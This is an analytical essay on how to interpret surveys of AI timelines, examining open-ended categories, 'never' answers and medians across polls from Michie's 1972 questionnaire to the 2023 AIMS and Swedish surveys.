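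Their method is still useful, because a pollster can check who says "it cannot be answered". If most of these people know little about AI, they probably have no view. If specialists say it just as often, it is more likely to be a considered judgement about the question.

### Good reasons to refuse

Someone who has thought carefully about the question may still decline to give a date because the milestone is unclear. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by almost 70 years, so a respondent who wants to know which one the pollster means is being careful. Some milestones, such as AGI, are so vague that people can't agree on whether they have happened.

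Past predictions give another reason to refuse. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. The experts disagreed considerably, and the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala thought there were good reasons to expect such predictions to be poor. People become good forecasters when they get quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on an event that hasn't happened.

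Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their other findings don't depend on it, but they are weaker grounds for refusing to forecast than they seem. Only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012, because someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2050 could not yet have been proved wrong. The failures show that many people were too confident about early dates, but not that a cautious forecast with a wide range of dates is worthless.

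The most ambitious argument is that discoveries are unpredictable in principle. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. If human-level AI requires an idea that nobody has had, it is hard to see how anyone could predict when someone will have it. The argument is much weaker if existing methods only need more computing power, which is easier to project. The predictability of the date therefore depends partly on what AI still lacks, and researchers disagree about that.

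### Ruling out some years

People who refuse to name a year usually know more about the date than their answer suggests. Someone may have no idea whether human-level AI will take 30 years or 300 and still be almost certain that it won't arrive within a week. Popper's argument doesn't rule out that kind of confidence. Mathematicians can't say what the proof of an unsolved problem will look like, but they can reasonably bet that nobody will find one this week.

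A pollster can use this by asking about particular periods. In the invented poll, 22 people expect the milestone within 10 years. If we know nothing more about the 30 who said nobody can know, all of them might privately expect it then too, and the true figure could be as high as 52. If the pollster asks those 30 whether they can rule out the next 10 years, and 12 say yes, the figure can't be higher than 40, even though none of them has named a year.

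This works less well for later dates. A person who rules out only the next 10 years could accept a date 11 years from now, one in the year 3000, or no date at all, so we can't get a median from their answer. Further questions about 2050 and 2100 might narrow the range, but each one also pressures the person to invent an opinion. Someone who answers the third such question with "after 2050, I suppose" may just mean "no idea", as some people do when they write "50".

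Some people also have no single probability to report. They may feel that the chance of human-level AI by 2050 could be anything from 5% to 80%, with no reason to prefer one value to another. A pollster who insists on one number makes them claim more precision than they have. Manski and Molinari's question about ranges would suit them better, because they could accurately answer "5% to 80%".

Asking people to rule out years doesn't work when they object to the wording. Someone who thinks "human-level AI" could mean several things can't rule out even next week, because under one of those meanings it may already exist. They need a clearer definition before any question about dates will help.

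## What does "more than fifty years" tell us?

In the invented poll, eight people said that AI will take more than 50 years to do every job as well as people can. Their answer is censored, which means it gives only a lower limit. One of them may have 51 years in mind, another may have 500, and a third may think it will never happen but prefer not to sound dogmatic. Another 45 people chose one of the earlier periods, and any number of the eight could be thinking of a date 50 to 100 years away. So if we leave aside the 30 people who said the question cannot be answered, between 45 and 53 people expect the milestone within 100 years.

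The limit also moves with the year of the survey. "More than 50 years" meant after 2022 in a 1972 poll and after 2056 in a 2006 poll, and it means after 2076 today. A researcher who has always expected human-level AI in 2060 would have chosen "more than 50 years" in 2006 and "26 to 50 years" in 2016 without changing her mind. If a colleague chose "more than 50 years" both times, the earliest date his answer allowed would have become ten years later. If a pollster repeats the question and fewer people choose the last category, that alone doesn't show that anyone now expects an earlier date.

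Specialists have been answering questions like this since the 1970s, and other people have often read more into their answers than the options allowed.

### Computer scientists in 1972

Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, first tried his questionnaire on a small group of colleagues. According to Powell's archival history, *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), he gave it to participants at a Lake Como conference in June 1972, on the first day and again on the last. He then sent the same questions to the 67 computer scientists whose answers he published. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* had called it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, but Powell's research seems to confirm that he did.

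Respondents could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years for machine intelligence to reach adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, reports that nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years. Four of the 67 respondents apparently skipped the question, and 41% of the 63 who answered chose the open-ended category.

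*Future progress in artificial intelligence* has slightly different figures (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25) and labels them as percentages. They add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people too. A reader who trusts the label would conclude that a quarter of the experts chose "more than 50 years", when the real share was about 40%.

Whichever set of figures we use, the median answer was 50 years, which meant 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, uses this to challenge the idea that early AI researchers were always absurdly optimistic, since most later surveys have had medians of only 30 to 40 years. But she also notes that the options were coarse. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, and if many such respondents rounded up, the median of 50 is partly a result of the options offered.

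Michie's list had no "never", so anyone who thought the milestone impossible had to choose "more than 50 years" or skip the question. Nobody can now tell those people apart from the ones who expected it in the 2030s. Assuming that no computer had reached adult human intelligence by 2022, all 26 were right, and no later event can prove them wrong. Being right is less impressive when the answer covers every date after 2022 as well as "never".

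The post on Sotala's behalf also finds that Michie's experts were much more pessimistic than experts who had published predictions on their own initiative. The difference may well be real, since people who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to announce it. But the comparison required sorting everyone else's predictions into Michie's five categories, and it can't show how much later his most pessimistic experts expected the milestone to be.

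### The Dartmouth anniversary in 2006

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the summer workshop there that launched AI as a field. The audience answered the organisers' multiple-choice questions on wireless devices. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Vincent Müller, who took part, and Nick Bostrom later obtained them and printed a selection in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

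In one question, the organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "More than 50 years" and another 50 chose "Never". On the same day, the organisers also asked when we will understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, with the same five options.

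| Answer | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence (123 votes) | Understand the brain's architecture well enough (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| Between 26 and 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

Judging by their answers, the Dartmouth audience in 2006 was far more sceptical than Michie's computer scientists in 1972, even though "More than 50 years" drew 41% in both surveys. Michie's 41% had to include anyone who thought the milestone impossible, while the Dartmouth audience could choose "Never". The share who did not expect the milestone within 50 years is comparable in that respect, and it was 41% in 1972 and 81% in 2006. The 50 years also ended at different dates, 2022 for Michie's group and 2056 for the Dartmouth audience.

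They may not have been the same sort of people, however. Müller and Bostrom describe an audience with many prominent AI researchers, including the surviving participants of the original workshop, as well as some graduate students and a few theoreticians. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's warning that many of the voters were probably college students and not experts. The organisers' totals don't separate professors from students, so nobody can check whether the two groups disagreed.

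The results of a conference poll can depend heavily on who attends. When two AI companies polled people at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, only 2% said it would never exist and 37% expected it within 10 years, as the World Economic Forum (2018) reported. Opinion may have shifted in the twelve years between the polls, but people who think human-level AI is impossible also have little reason to attend a conference about it.

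Muehlhauser also doubted the question itself, because he thought some people might have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. The votes on the second question, about the brain, give this some support. "Never" votes fell from 50 on the first question to 15 on the second. Even if all 13 people who dropped out in between had voted "Never" on the first, at least 22 people must have switched from "Never" to a date, provided nobody new joined in. Those people apparently believed that we will one day know enough about the brain to simulate human thought, but that machines will never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. They could hold both views if they thought that intelligence involves more than thought, or that nobody will ever build such a simulation even once we know how.

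The organisers' version of the question includes the word "earliest", but AI Impacts quotes it as asking only when computers will be able to do this. Someone who thinks human-level AI will most likely take 80 years, but could just possibly take 30, should answer "More than 50 years" to "when" and "Between 26 and 50 years" to "the earliest". If the organisers' version is correct and people read it carefully, the 41% were ruling out the next 50 years rather than giving their best guess. It's hard to know how carefully people read a question on a screen in a conference hall.

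### The AAAI Fellows in 2016

The best-known argument about an open-ended category began with a one-question poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows are researchers honoured for a long record of important work. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked the Fellows when they thought we would achieve it.

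AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 Fellows who replied. None chose "In the next 10 years", 6 (7.5%) chose "In the next 10-25 years", 54 (67.5%) chose "In more than 25 years" and 20 (25%) chose "Never." AI Impacts isn't certain that the Fellows picked from these four options, since they could have typed in numbers that Etzioni grouped later. But Stuart Russell, one of the respondents, has described his answer as "more than 25 years".

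| Poll | Last dated option | Earliest date it allowed | Share who chose it | Share who chose "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | More than 50 years | After 2022 | 41% | Not offered |
| AI@50, 2006 | More than 50 years | After 2056 | 41% | 41% |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | In more than 25 years | After 2041 | 67.5% | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, the 67.5% who put superintelligence more than 25 years away belong with the 25% who said "Never", so 92.5% of the Fellows placed it beyond that horizon.

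Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected most strongly to the step from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat". Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself and was worried about superintelligence. Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was criticising, also expected it to take a long time. He had written that the medians in his own survey of experts "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither man considered superintelligence a threat, although both had publicly warned about it. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would let us ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, because those also lie decades ahead.

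They also pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked about it in a survey from 2012 and 2013, whose respondents included 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI. More than half of those 29 gave at least a 15% chance that machines as capable as people would have a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity.

Finally, Dafoe and Russell argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. The median respondent among the most cited authors gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050. The group's median was only a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within 30 years after that. A person with these views would naturally answer "more than 25 years" when asked about superintelligence in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked and Dafoe was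 a research associate, mentions a more detailed comparison by the two authors that also found the surveys similar.

Etzioni responded in November but did not address the objection about "more than 25 years". He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he and his critics agreed that personal attacks should be avoided, that claims about AI risk should be judged by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still described his data as unique, and wrote only that "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

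### What the Fellows' answers allowed

Etzioni was right to report that 92.5% of the Fellows did not expect superintelligence by 2041, and the figure is useful to anyone who had read that superintelligence was imminent. But the poll doesn't support his claim about the "foreseeable horizon", because none of the Fellows said how far ahead their horizon was. All of the 54 could have expected superintelligence in the 2040s. The share who expected it within 50 years could be anywhere from 7.5% to 75%.

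An answer about the most likely date also gives little information about risk. A Fellow who thought there was a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have ticked "In more than 25 years", because that was the more likely outcome. Few people would describe something so important as beyond the horizon if it had a 30% chance of happening by then.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni's article could equally well have used the same numbers for a headline saying that three-quarters of experts consider superintelligence inevitable. That figure comes from adding the 67.5% to the 7.5% instead of to the 25%. The alternative headline fails too, because people who pick a period may only think the milestone more likely than not. But the comparison is a good one, because the same 54 people make up most of both totals and their answer supports neither headline.

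The claim that the two surveys are consistent is true but weaker than it sounds, because a category that covers every date after 2041 is consistent with almost any forecast that isn't early. If Müller and Bostrom's experts had given a median of 2150, the AAAI poll would have been consistent with that too. Also, 113 of the 193 Fellows didn't reply, and a few more answers from people with strong feelings about Bostrom's book could have changed the shares noticeably in either direction.

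### How the list of options shifts the answers

Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in *Response Scales* (1985) that people take information from the answer options, whereas so far we have assumed that they know roughly what they think and pick the option that matches it. The researchers asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours".

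Both lists had a boundary at two and a half hours, so Schwarz and colleagues could compare the groups. 16% of people given the first list reported watching more than that, compared with 38% of those given the second. Their explanation is that people assume the researchers know what is normal and have put it in the middle of the list. Someone who isn't sure how much they watch, but thinks they are fairly average, then picks something near the middle. On the first list, "more than two and a half hours" is the last box, so it looks like an answer for people who watch an unusual amount of television.

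The layout of a list can have a similar effect. Roger Tourangeau, Mick Couper and Frederick Conrad added "don't know" and "no opinion" to the end of a rating scale in a web survey (*Spacing, Position, and Order*, 2004). When no line separated these options from the scale, people's answers shifted towards that end, apparently because they mistook the visual middle of the whole list for the middle of the scale. A timeline question that ends with "more than 50 years", "never" and "not sure" in one unbroken column could push answers later in the same way.

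These experiments concern habits and opinions, not dates, so we can't assume the effect is the same size for AI timelines, but there are reasons to expect a larger one. In *Behavioral Frequency Judgments* (1995), Geeta Menon, Priya Raghubir and Schwarz found that the list of options has little effect on answers about things people do regularly and can easily recall, and much more on answers about irregular behaviour, which they have to estimate. People also have to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. A member of the public who has never thought about the date has little to go on except the question and the options, and may reasonably suppose that whoever wrote the list had consulted an expert.

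Specialists are probably harder to influence, at least if they already have a date in mind. The AAAI poll offers slight evidence of this. Two of its three dated options fell within 25 years, which might have suggested to the Fellows that this was the normal range, yet only six of the 80 chose either. If the options did pull anyone towards earlier dates, the true share who expected superintelligence after 2041 was higher than the poll shows. Etzioni's 92.5% would then be an underestimate, but that wouldn't support his interpretation of it.

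For polls of the public, the risk is more serious. All four closed periods on Bryson Gillette's list fell within the next 20 years, so respondents who looked to the list for guidance would have seen mostly near dates. A split ballot using Schwarz's design could measure this effect. Half the sample would see periods that divide up the next 20 years, followed by "more than 20 years". The other half would see "within 20 years" as the first option, followed by periods that run to 50, 100 and 200 years. If the share who expect the milestone within 20 years differs much between the halves, the choice of periods is affecting the answers.

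### Better questions about the far future

Pollsters can make a vague last category more informative by adding cut-offs, such as 100 and 200 years. In the AAAI poll, a single extra cut-off at 50 years would have shown whether most of the 54 expected superintelligence within a working lifetime. The new options need clear wording. Another question at AI@50 offered "within the next 100 years or more", and 29% of voters chose it. The option seems to end at 100 years, but "or more" removes the limit, so we can't tell what those voters meant. Pollsters who plan to repeat a question should also print the calendar year next to each period, so that readers don't mistake a later cut-off date for a change of opinion.

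Müller and Bostrom removed the open-ended category. For each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, their respondents either selected a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". This distinguishes doubt from disbelief. Of 170 respondents, only 2 ticked "never" for the 10% chance and 7 for the 50% chance, but 28 did so for the 90% chance. So at least 21 people thought that machines would at some point have an even chance of matching us at most jobs, but would not commit to 90% at any date. In a poll with a single list of periods, some of them would probably have ticked "more than 50 years" and others "never". The drawback is that nobody can choose a year from a range of three thousand with real precision, and a person who selects 4000 may simply mean "never".

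Schwarz's results suggest that adding far-off options to the list would influence people's answers, because 60 years will look moderate on a list that runs to 200. A pollster can avoid this by showing everyone the ordinary list, recording their answers, and then asking only the people who chose "more than 50 years" whether they expect the milestone within 100 years, later than that, or never. These people have already answered the main question, so the new options can't change that answer.

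In the invented poll, the follow-up would go to eight people. Suppose five of them say within 100 years, one says later and two say they don't think it will ever happen. Leaving aside the 30 who gave no answer, the number who expect the milestone within 100 years is now 50, when before it could have been anywhere from 45 to 53. The number of "never" answers rises from 17 to 19. The follow-up should offer a "don't know" option too, because some of the eight may have chosen "more than 50 years" only because it sounded like a long time.

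## How do these answers change the headline figure?

The newspaper that wants one figure from the invented poll should avoid the average, because a few very remote dates can distort it. The median is much less affected by those dates. It also works when some people say "never", but only if the newspaper includes those people when calculating it.

### Why an average of dates fails

The clearest example is a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked 774 AI researchers about the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. About half of them had to say how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) summarises the raw answers. For a 50% chance, the median answer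 was 70 years and the average was about 784,000 years.

Other researchers in the same survey answered the version about every task instead of every occupation, and their averages are just as odd.

| Years until the chance reaches | 15% answered this or less | Median | 85% answered this or less | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| All occupations, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
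| All occupations, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |
| All tasks, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| All tasks, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| All tasks, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |

The researchers typed their answers into a text box, so they could enter any number. If about 387 people answered the question on occupations, with an average of 784,000 years, their answers add up to roughly 300 million years. The 85% who said 200 years or less can't have contributed more than about 66,000 of those years. Three people who each typed 100 million would account for nearly all the rest. The real entries may have been different, but at most 15% of the respondents produced almost the whole average.

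Someone who types 100 million years most likely means "never". If they had typed a billion instead, the average would have been about ten times as high, although their opinion would have been the same.

No early answer can balance an extremely late one because, as Adamczewski points out, answers in years have a lower limit but no upper one. The lowest possible answer is zero, which is 70 years below the median, while a late answer can be any number of years above it.

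An analyst could replace very large answers with a smaller number, but the average then depends on the number chosen. Suppose 99 people say 20 years and one says a million. The average is about 10,000 years. If the analyst replaces the million with 1,000, the average falls to about 30, and nothing in the data shows whether 1,000 was the right choice.

If one person answers "never" instead of "a million years", the mean can't be calculated, because "never" isn't a number. The analyst has to invent a date for that person or leave them out. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging researchers' probabilities of full automation by each year, which can't exceed 100%. This gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

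### A rule for the median

A median depends only on the order of the answers, so a "never" answer can be included by ranking it after every date.

This gives a simple rule. Let *n* be the share of people who say "never", so that the remaining 1 − *n* gave a date. The median is the date by which half of everyone expects the milestone. Only people with a date can belong to that half, so we have to go further than halfway through their answers. The exact point is

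0.5 / (1 − *n*)

of the way through the dated answers, counting from the earliest. Statisticians call a point like this a *quantile*. If 10% of people say "never", the median for everyone is the date 56% of the way through the dated answers. If 25% do, it is 67% of the way through, and if 40% do, it is 83%.

When *n* reaches one half, the formula gives 100%, and from then on there is no median year. A newspaper could still report that most respondents don't expect the milestone, but any year it printed would describe only a minority of them.

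If a published median leaves out the "never" answers, half of the people who gave a date expect the milestone by that year. They make up (1 − *n*)/2 of all respondents, where *n* is the share who said "never". If 40% said "never" and the published median is 2040, then 30% of all respondents expect the milestone by 2040, not 50%.

### Four medians from one poll

The people in the invented poll chose periods, not exact years, so finding a median year takes one more assumption, usually that the answers within each period are evenly spread. For example, the 14 people who chose "11 to 25 years" would be spread across those 15 years, a little over a year apart. Estimating the median this way is called *interpolation*.

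| Who counts | People | Position of the middle | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers within 50 years | 45 | 22.5 | About 10.5 years |
| "More than 50 years" as well | 53 | 26.5 | About 15 years |
| "Never" as well | 70 | 35 | About 24 years |
| "It cannot be answered" as well, as people who don't expect it | 100 | 50 | More than 50 years |

In the first row, the middle is only half a person past the 22 people who said "within 10 years", which adds about half a year. In the third row, it is 13 people past them, nearly at the end of the period. The rule also puts the middle at person 35. Of the 70 people, 17 said "never" and 53 gave dated answers, so we divide 0.5 by 53/70 to get 0.66, and 66% of 53 is 35.

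The first row seems the hardest to defend, because the lack of an exact date is no reason to leave out the eight people who chose "more than 50 years". Their answers all fall after the median, so we can calculate it without knowing the dates.

In the last row, the median falls among those eight people's answers, so we can't get a median year from the poll. Different assumptions about the 30 people who said the question can't be answered would give different medians.

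So the newspaper could report that people expect AI to do every job in about ten years, or in more than fifty, and its arithmetic would be correct either way. It would be safer to print a figure that doesn't depend on a median, such as the 22 out of 100 people who said "within 10 years".

### Sweden: 11 years, "beyond 20 years" or never

The survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues shows how far apart these figures can be with real respondents. They asked Swedes about six possible effects of AI and counted "will not lead to" as "never". The medians in this table are interpolated within the survey's time periods.

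| Possible effect of AI | "Never" | Median of those who gave a period | Share of everyone expecting it within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 17.4% | 8 years | 57% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 59.1% | 8 years | 28% |
| Major improvement in standard of living | 59.7% | 10 years | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 61.3% | 7 years | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 66.1% | 15 years | 10% |
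| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 71.6% | 11 years | 13% |

Among respondents who gave a period for when AI will do all jobs, the median is about 11 years. But only about 14% of the whole sample expect it by then, and the median respondent is one of the 71.6% who said it will not happen. The headline "Swedes expect AI to do every job within 11 years" would therefore be badly wrong.

The paper's abstract has yet another version, that developments such as artificial general intelligence "were projected beyond 20 years". Only 5.4% of the sample chose "more than 20 years" for AI that does all jobs, fewer than chose 6–10 years. The statement makes more sense if it includes the people who said "will not", since 77% of the sample did not expect this kind of AI within 20 years. But most readers would take "projected beyond 20 years" to mean that people expect it after that, when most of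 the 77% said it will not happen.

The abstract could be right by accident if enough of the Swedes who said "will not" were thinking only of the next few decades. If at least three in ten of them were, then about half of the whole sample or less meant "never", and the median respondent expects this kind of AI in more than 20 years. If fewer were, there is no median date. The median can't be 11 years in either case, because only 22.9% of the sample chose a period within the next 20 years.

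The problem is much smaller for medical breakthroughs. Leaving out the 17.4% who said "never" lowers the median by little more than a year, from about 9 years to about 7.7. In the invented poll, "never" answers were not much more common, at 24% of the 70 people in the third row, but they moved the median by nine years.

The difference comes from how closely the answers near the median are clustered. About 35% of the Swedes expected medical breakthroughs in 6–10 years, so shifting the median past another 9% of the sample moves it by little more than a year. In the invented poll, only 14 people gave answers in the 15 years from year 10 to year 25, so shifting the median past a few of them moves it much further. Readers therefore need to see the dates as well as the share of "never" answers to tell how much those answers matter.

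Comparing the six effects without the "never" answers also leads to strange conclusions. By the medians in the table, Swedes expect democracy to deteriorate slightly sooner than they expect AI to produce medical breakthroughs, but twice as many expect the breakthroughs within 10 years as expect the deterioration. Fors Connolly and colleagues kept "never" in their table partly because the number of people who expected an effect at all varied so much that comparing only those people would have been misleading. They called the answer "a legitimate temporal perspective rather than a missing value".

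### Two years to general intelligence

The Sentience Institute wrote in its summary of the 2023 AIMS survey of the public that the median estimate for when AI will have "general intelligence" was "only two years from now". The median was five years for human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence.

The two-year figure comes from the supplement to AIMS, for which Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. Respondents could say that this kind of AI already exists, give a number of years, or say that it will never happen. The medians exclude people who think it will never happen, according to a note to the results table. In the summary, this exclusion appears in a chart caption but not in the sentence about two years, which is the part people are likely to quote.

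Analysts also have to decide how to count "already exists". In its report on the main 2023 AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute counted people who thought that sentient AI already exists as having answered zero years. That seems reasonable, since they clearly belong before everyone who named a future date. It presumably did the same for general intelligence. "Already" answers therefore lower the median, while "never" answers have no effect on it.

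When Anthis and colleagues asked about sentient AI, about 20% of respondents said that it already exists, 10% said never, and the remaining 70% gave a number of years. The median among those who gave a number was 10 years. Counting the "already" answers as zeros lowered it to 5 years.

If there were exactly 100 respondents, their answers, ordered from earliest to latest, would be 20 of "already", 70 numbers and 10 of "never".

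- The middle of the 70 is the 35th of them, who said 10 years.
- With the 20 "already" answers added, there are 90 people. The middle is the 45th, who is the 25th of those with a number and said 5 years.
- With the "never" answers added too, the middle is the 50th person, or the 30th of those with a number.

The 30th person falls between the 25th and the 35th, so the median for everyone must be between 5 and 10 years. Leaving out "never" made the published figure somewhat too early, but the median is still near when those answers are included. The "already" answers probably matter more here.

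We can't do the same for general intelligence, because Anthis and colleagues show the shares of "already" and "never" only in a chart. But the two-year median means that at least half of the people who didn't say "never" said two years or less, or that it already exists. If 10% said "never", as with sentient AI, that group is at least 45% of everyone, and the overall median may be only slightly later. If 30% said "never", the group could be as little as 35% of everyone. The overall median would then be the date by which 71% of the people who didn't say "never" expect general intelligence, which might be much later than two years.

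Pauketat and colleagues conclude that "most people" expect AI to reach seemingly advanced levels within just a few years. That may well be true of this sample, but a median that leaves out the "never" answers isn't enough to show it.

The order of the medians is also a reason for caution. General intelligence comes three years before human-level AI, which arrives at the same time as superintelligence. A researcher would normally put the first two close together and superintelligence later. The supplement did not define these terms, and someone who had just tried ChatGPT may have thought "general intelligence" described it. People also tend to guess round numbers such as five years, so three medians of exactly five may reflect that habit more than any difference between the milestones.

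The figure also reappears in a report on a later survey. In the report on the 2024 wave, published in February 2026, Pauketat and colleagues write that the US public "expects" sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence to emerge within 2–5 years. But the 2024 wave asked only when AI would be sentient and when the welfare of AIs would become an important social issue. The two years for general intelligence must come from the supplement, which the Sentience Institute ran only once, in mid-2023. The median respondent's answer therefore pointed to mid-2025, but someone who reads the sentence in 2026 and counts from there gets 2028.

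### What does "on average" mean?

Public First's two polls of March 2023 show that a headline figure can reveal little about how it was calculated. For the US poll of 2,052 adults, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports in its summary that respondents "on average" expected human-level AGI to arrive between 2023 and 2029, but later gives the median as 2030–2039. It also gives two figures for the share of respondents who think that AGI already exists, 28% in the summary and 21% in the main text.

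The British report, which has the same title, probably explains this. In it, Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) describe a poll of 2,003 UK adults. Their summary and main text agree on 2030–2039, and 21% of respondents said that AGI had already been developed. The American report contains the passage with these figures word for word. The company seems to have used the British text as a template and forgotten to replace the numbers. If so, the American summary is more likely to be right. But someone who read only the American report could not tell which of the two decades was right.

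The British report also helps clarify the phrase "on average". It gives 2030–2039 as the "average" in the summary and as the "median" in the main text, so both words must refer to the median. The median suits this data better than the mean, because calculating a mean from a list of decades would require inventing a date for each one.

It is less clear which respondents the median covers. Neither report gives the full list of answers or explains how people who expected no date were counted. There were some such people, because 13% of the British respondents and 12% of the Americans said in another question that an AI could never be as smart as a human. If Dupont and colleagues left those people out of the British median, the rule puts the median for everyone 57% of the way through the remaining answers instead of halfway. That point could still be in the 2030s, or it could be in the 2040s,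 depending on how many people chose each decade.

People who didn't know may have been a bigger group. When the pollsters asked which animal comes closest to today's most advanced AI in intelligence, "don't know" was the most common answer in both countries, ahead of the 29% of Americans and 27% of Britons who chose a human adult. If a similar share had no idea when AGI would arrive, the phrase "on average, the respondents to our survey" describes only some of the respondents.

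### A trend that isn't there

Leaving out "never" answers is most misleading when a pollster repeats a survey. Suppose that, of 100 people asked about a milestone, 35 say it is 10 years away, 25 say 30 years and 40 say 60 years. The median answer is 30 years.

A year later, the pollster asks the same people again. The first two groups give the same answers, but the 40 people who said 60 years now say "never". The pollster leaves them out and calculates the median of the remaining 60 people. More than half of those 60 said 10 years, so the median drops from 30 years to 10.

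Nobody expects the milestone any sooner, and 40 people have stopped expecting it at all, yet a newspaper would report that people's timelines have shortened dramatically. If the pollster had kept the "never" answers, the median would still be 30 years, because the 40 sceptics' answers would still be above the median.

The opposite can also happen, and may be more likely for AI. Suppose the two polls came in reverse order, and 40 people who used to think the milestone impossible saw what new systems can do and decided it would come in 60 years. The median of the dated answers would rise from 10 years to 30, so the public would seem to have become more sceptical even though these 40 people had become less sceptical.

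Reporting what share of the whole sample expects the milestone by each of a few fixed years avoids this problem. In both polls, 35% of people expect it within 10 years and 60% within 30. Only the share for 60 years differs, at 100% in one poll and 60% in the other, and that is where people changed their minds.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to give later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence, and they took this as a sign that expertise goes with more cautious timelines. But the correlation appears to cover only people who gave a period. One sign is a correlation of −0.119 between age and the date for AI that does all jobs, which their table doesn't mark as statistically significant. It would be significant in a sample of 938 people, but it falls just short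 of significance among the roughly 265 who gave a period.

This leaves room for another explanation. People who know more about AI may answer "more than 20 years" where others with similar doubts answer that superintelligence will not happen. Those who know more would then give later dates on average, even though more of them expect superintelligence. The correlation is weak (0.14). Comparing the share of "will not" answers at each level of knowledge would show which explanation is better.

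A trend in the AIMS results needs the same check. According to the Sentience Institute, Americans gave significantly shorter timelines for sentient AI in 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the change may well be real. But because the median leaves out "never" and counts "already exists" as zero, it would also fall if people who had given distant dates switched to "never", or if more people came to believe that today's AI is sentient. The second possibility seems unlikely to explain much, since the share who believe this didn't change significantly. To rule out the first, we would need to compare the share of "never" answers in 2021 and 2023.

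## How can dates, open-ended answers and "never" be combined?

A median uses only the order of people's answers, and it no longer gives a date once half of them say "never". An analyst can keep more information by turning each person's answer into a cumulative distribution and averaging the distributions. This works for people who give probabilities, tick a period or say "never", as long as the analyst lets the curves stay below 100%.

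### Curves that level off

Each person's curve shows how likely they think the milestone is to happen by each year. The gap between the top of the curve and 100% is the probability they give to "never". If someone gives "never" a 40% chance, their curve rises to 60% and stays there. If someone simply answers "never", their curve is a flat line at 0%.

The analyst then pools the curves by taking their average at each year. Here is how that works for three people.

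| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Clara | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13% | 33% | 50% | 53% |

The pooled curve reaches 50% in 2100 and levels off at 53%. If the analyst had left Clara out because she gave no date, the average of the other two would have reached 50% in 2060, forty years earlier.

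A report should give the pooled curve, or its values at a few years, and the level at which it flattens out, which is the average probability that the event ever happens. It should give a median year only if the curve reaches 50%. If Ben's curve had levelled off at 45%, the pooled curve would have levelled off at 48%, and there would be no median.

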